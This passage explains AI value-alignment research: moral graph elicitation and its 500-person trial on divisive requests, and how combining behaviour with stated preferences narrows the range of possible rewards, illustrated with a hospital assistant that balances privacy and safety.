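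In moral graph elicitation, a chatbot interviews people about how a model should answer a difficult request. It writes each person's value on a card in concrete terms. Instead of "freedom", for example, a card might describe an answer that encourages someone to make their own choice without imposing an agenda. Participants then see two cards and say which value is wiser in that context. Their answers form a moral graph, in which each link runs from one value to another that people consider wiser in a stated context. The graph plays a similar role to CNIRL's activation function, but its priorities come from people's explicit judgements instead of their behaviour.

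The team tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had designated these women as experts.

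These results are encouraging about the process, but Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work, so nobody in the trial saw how such a model would behave. A graph could also fail to identify a wisest value, because its links can form a circle, as majority votes can. The team accepts that the approach is not well suited to situations where one side must lose for the other to win. Ana and Ben would be in that situation if no sensor were available in the shared room.

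### What behaviour can still show

An assistant that follows agreed norms still has to learn what particular people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target but keep them as evidence about values. The assistant can't learn from a privacy norm whether Ben minds a camera more than a nurse who comes in without knocking. It might learn this from his behaviour, which could also suggest something he hadn't thought to mention.

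People's behaviour and statements can each narrow what the other leaves open. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if two kinds of data can each rule out rewards that the other can't, combining them leaves fewer possible rewards than either kind alone. For example, Ana's choice of close watching put her safety weight between 0.6 and 1. If she also says that privacy deserves at least a fifth of the total weight, the range shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.8. Combining the evidence this way requires a correct model of both her choices and her statements, which a program may not have, as in the example of Alice's toast and cake. Most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so watching Ana in a second setting may help more than collecting another kind of evidence in the first.

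People can also use behaviour to check whether a system follows its written principles. Zhang and colleagues did something similar by inferring the models' priorities from their answers. The hospital could record its assistant's choices at night and during visiting hours and look for one ranking of norms that explains both. If no single ranking explained both, the assistant might be misreading one of the contexts, or the hospital might have written a principle that means different things in the two.
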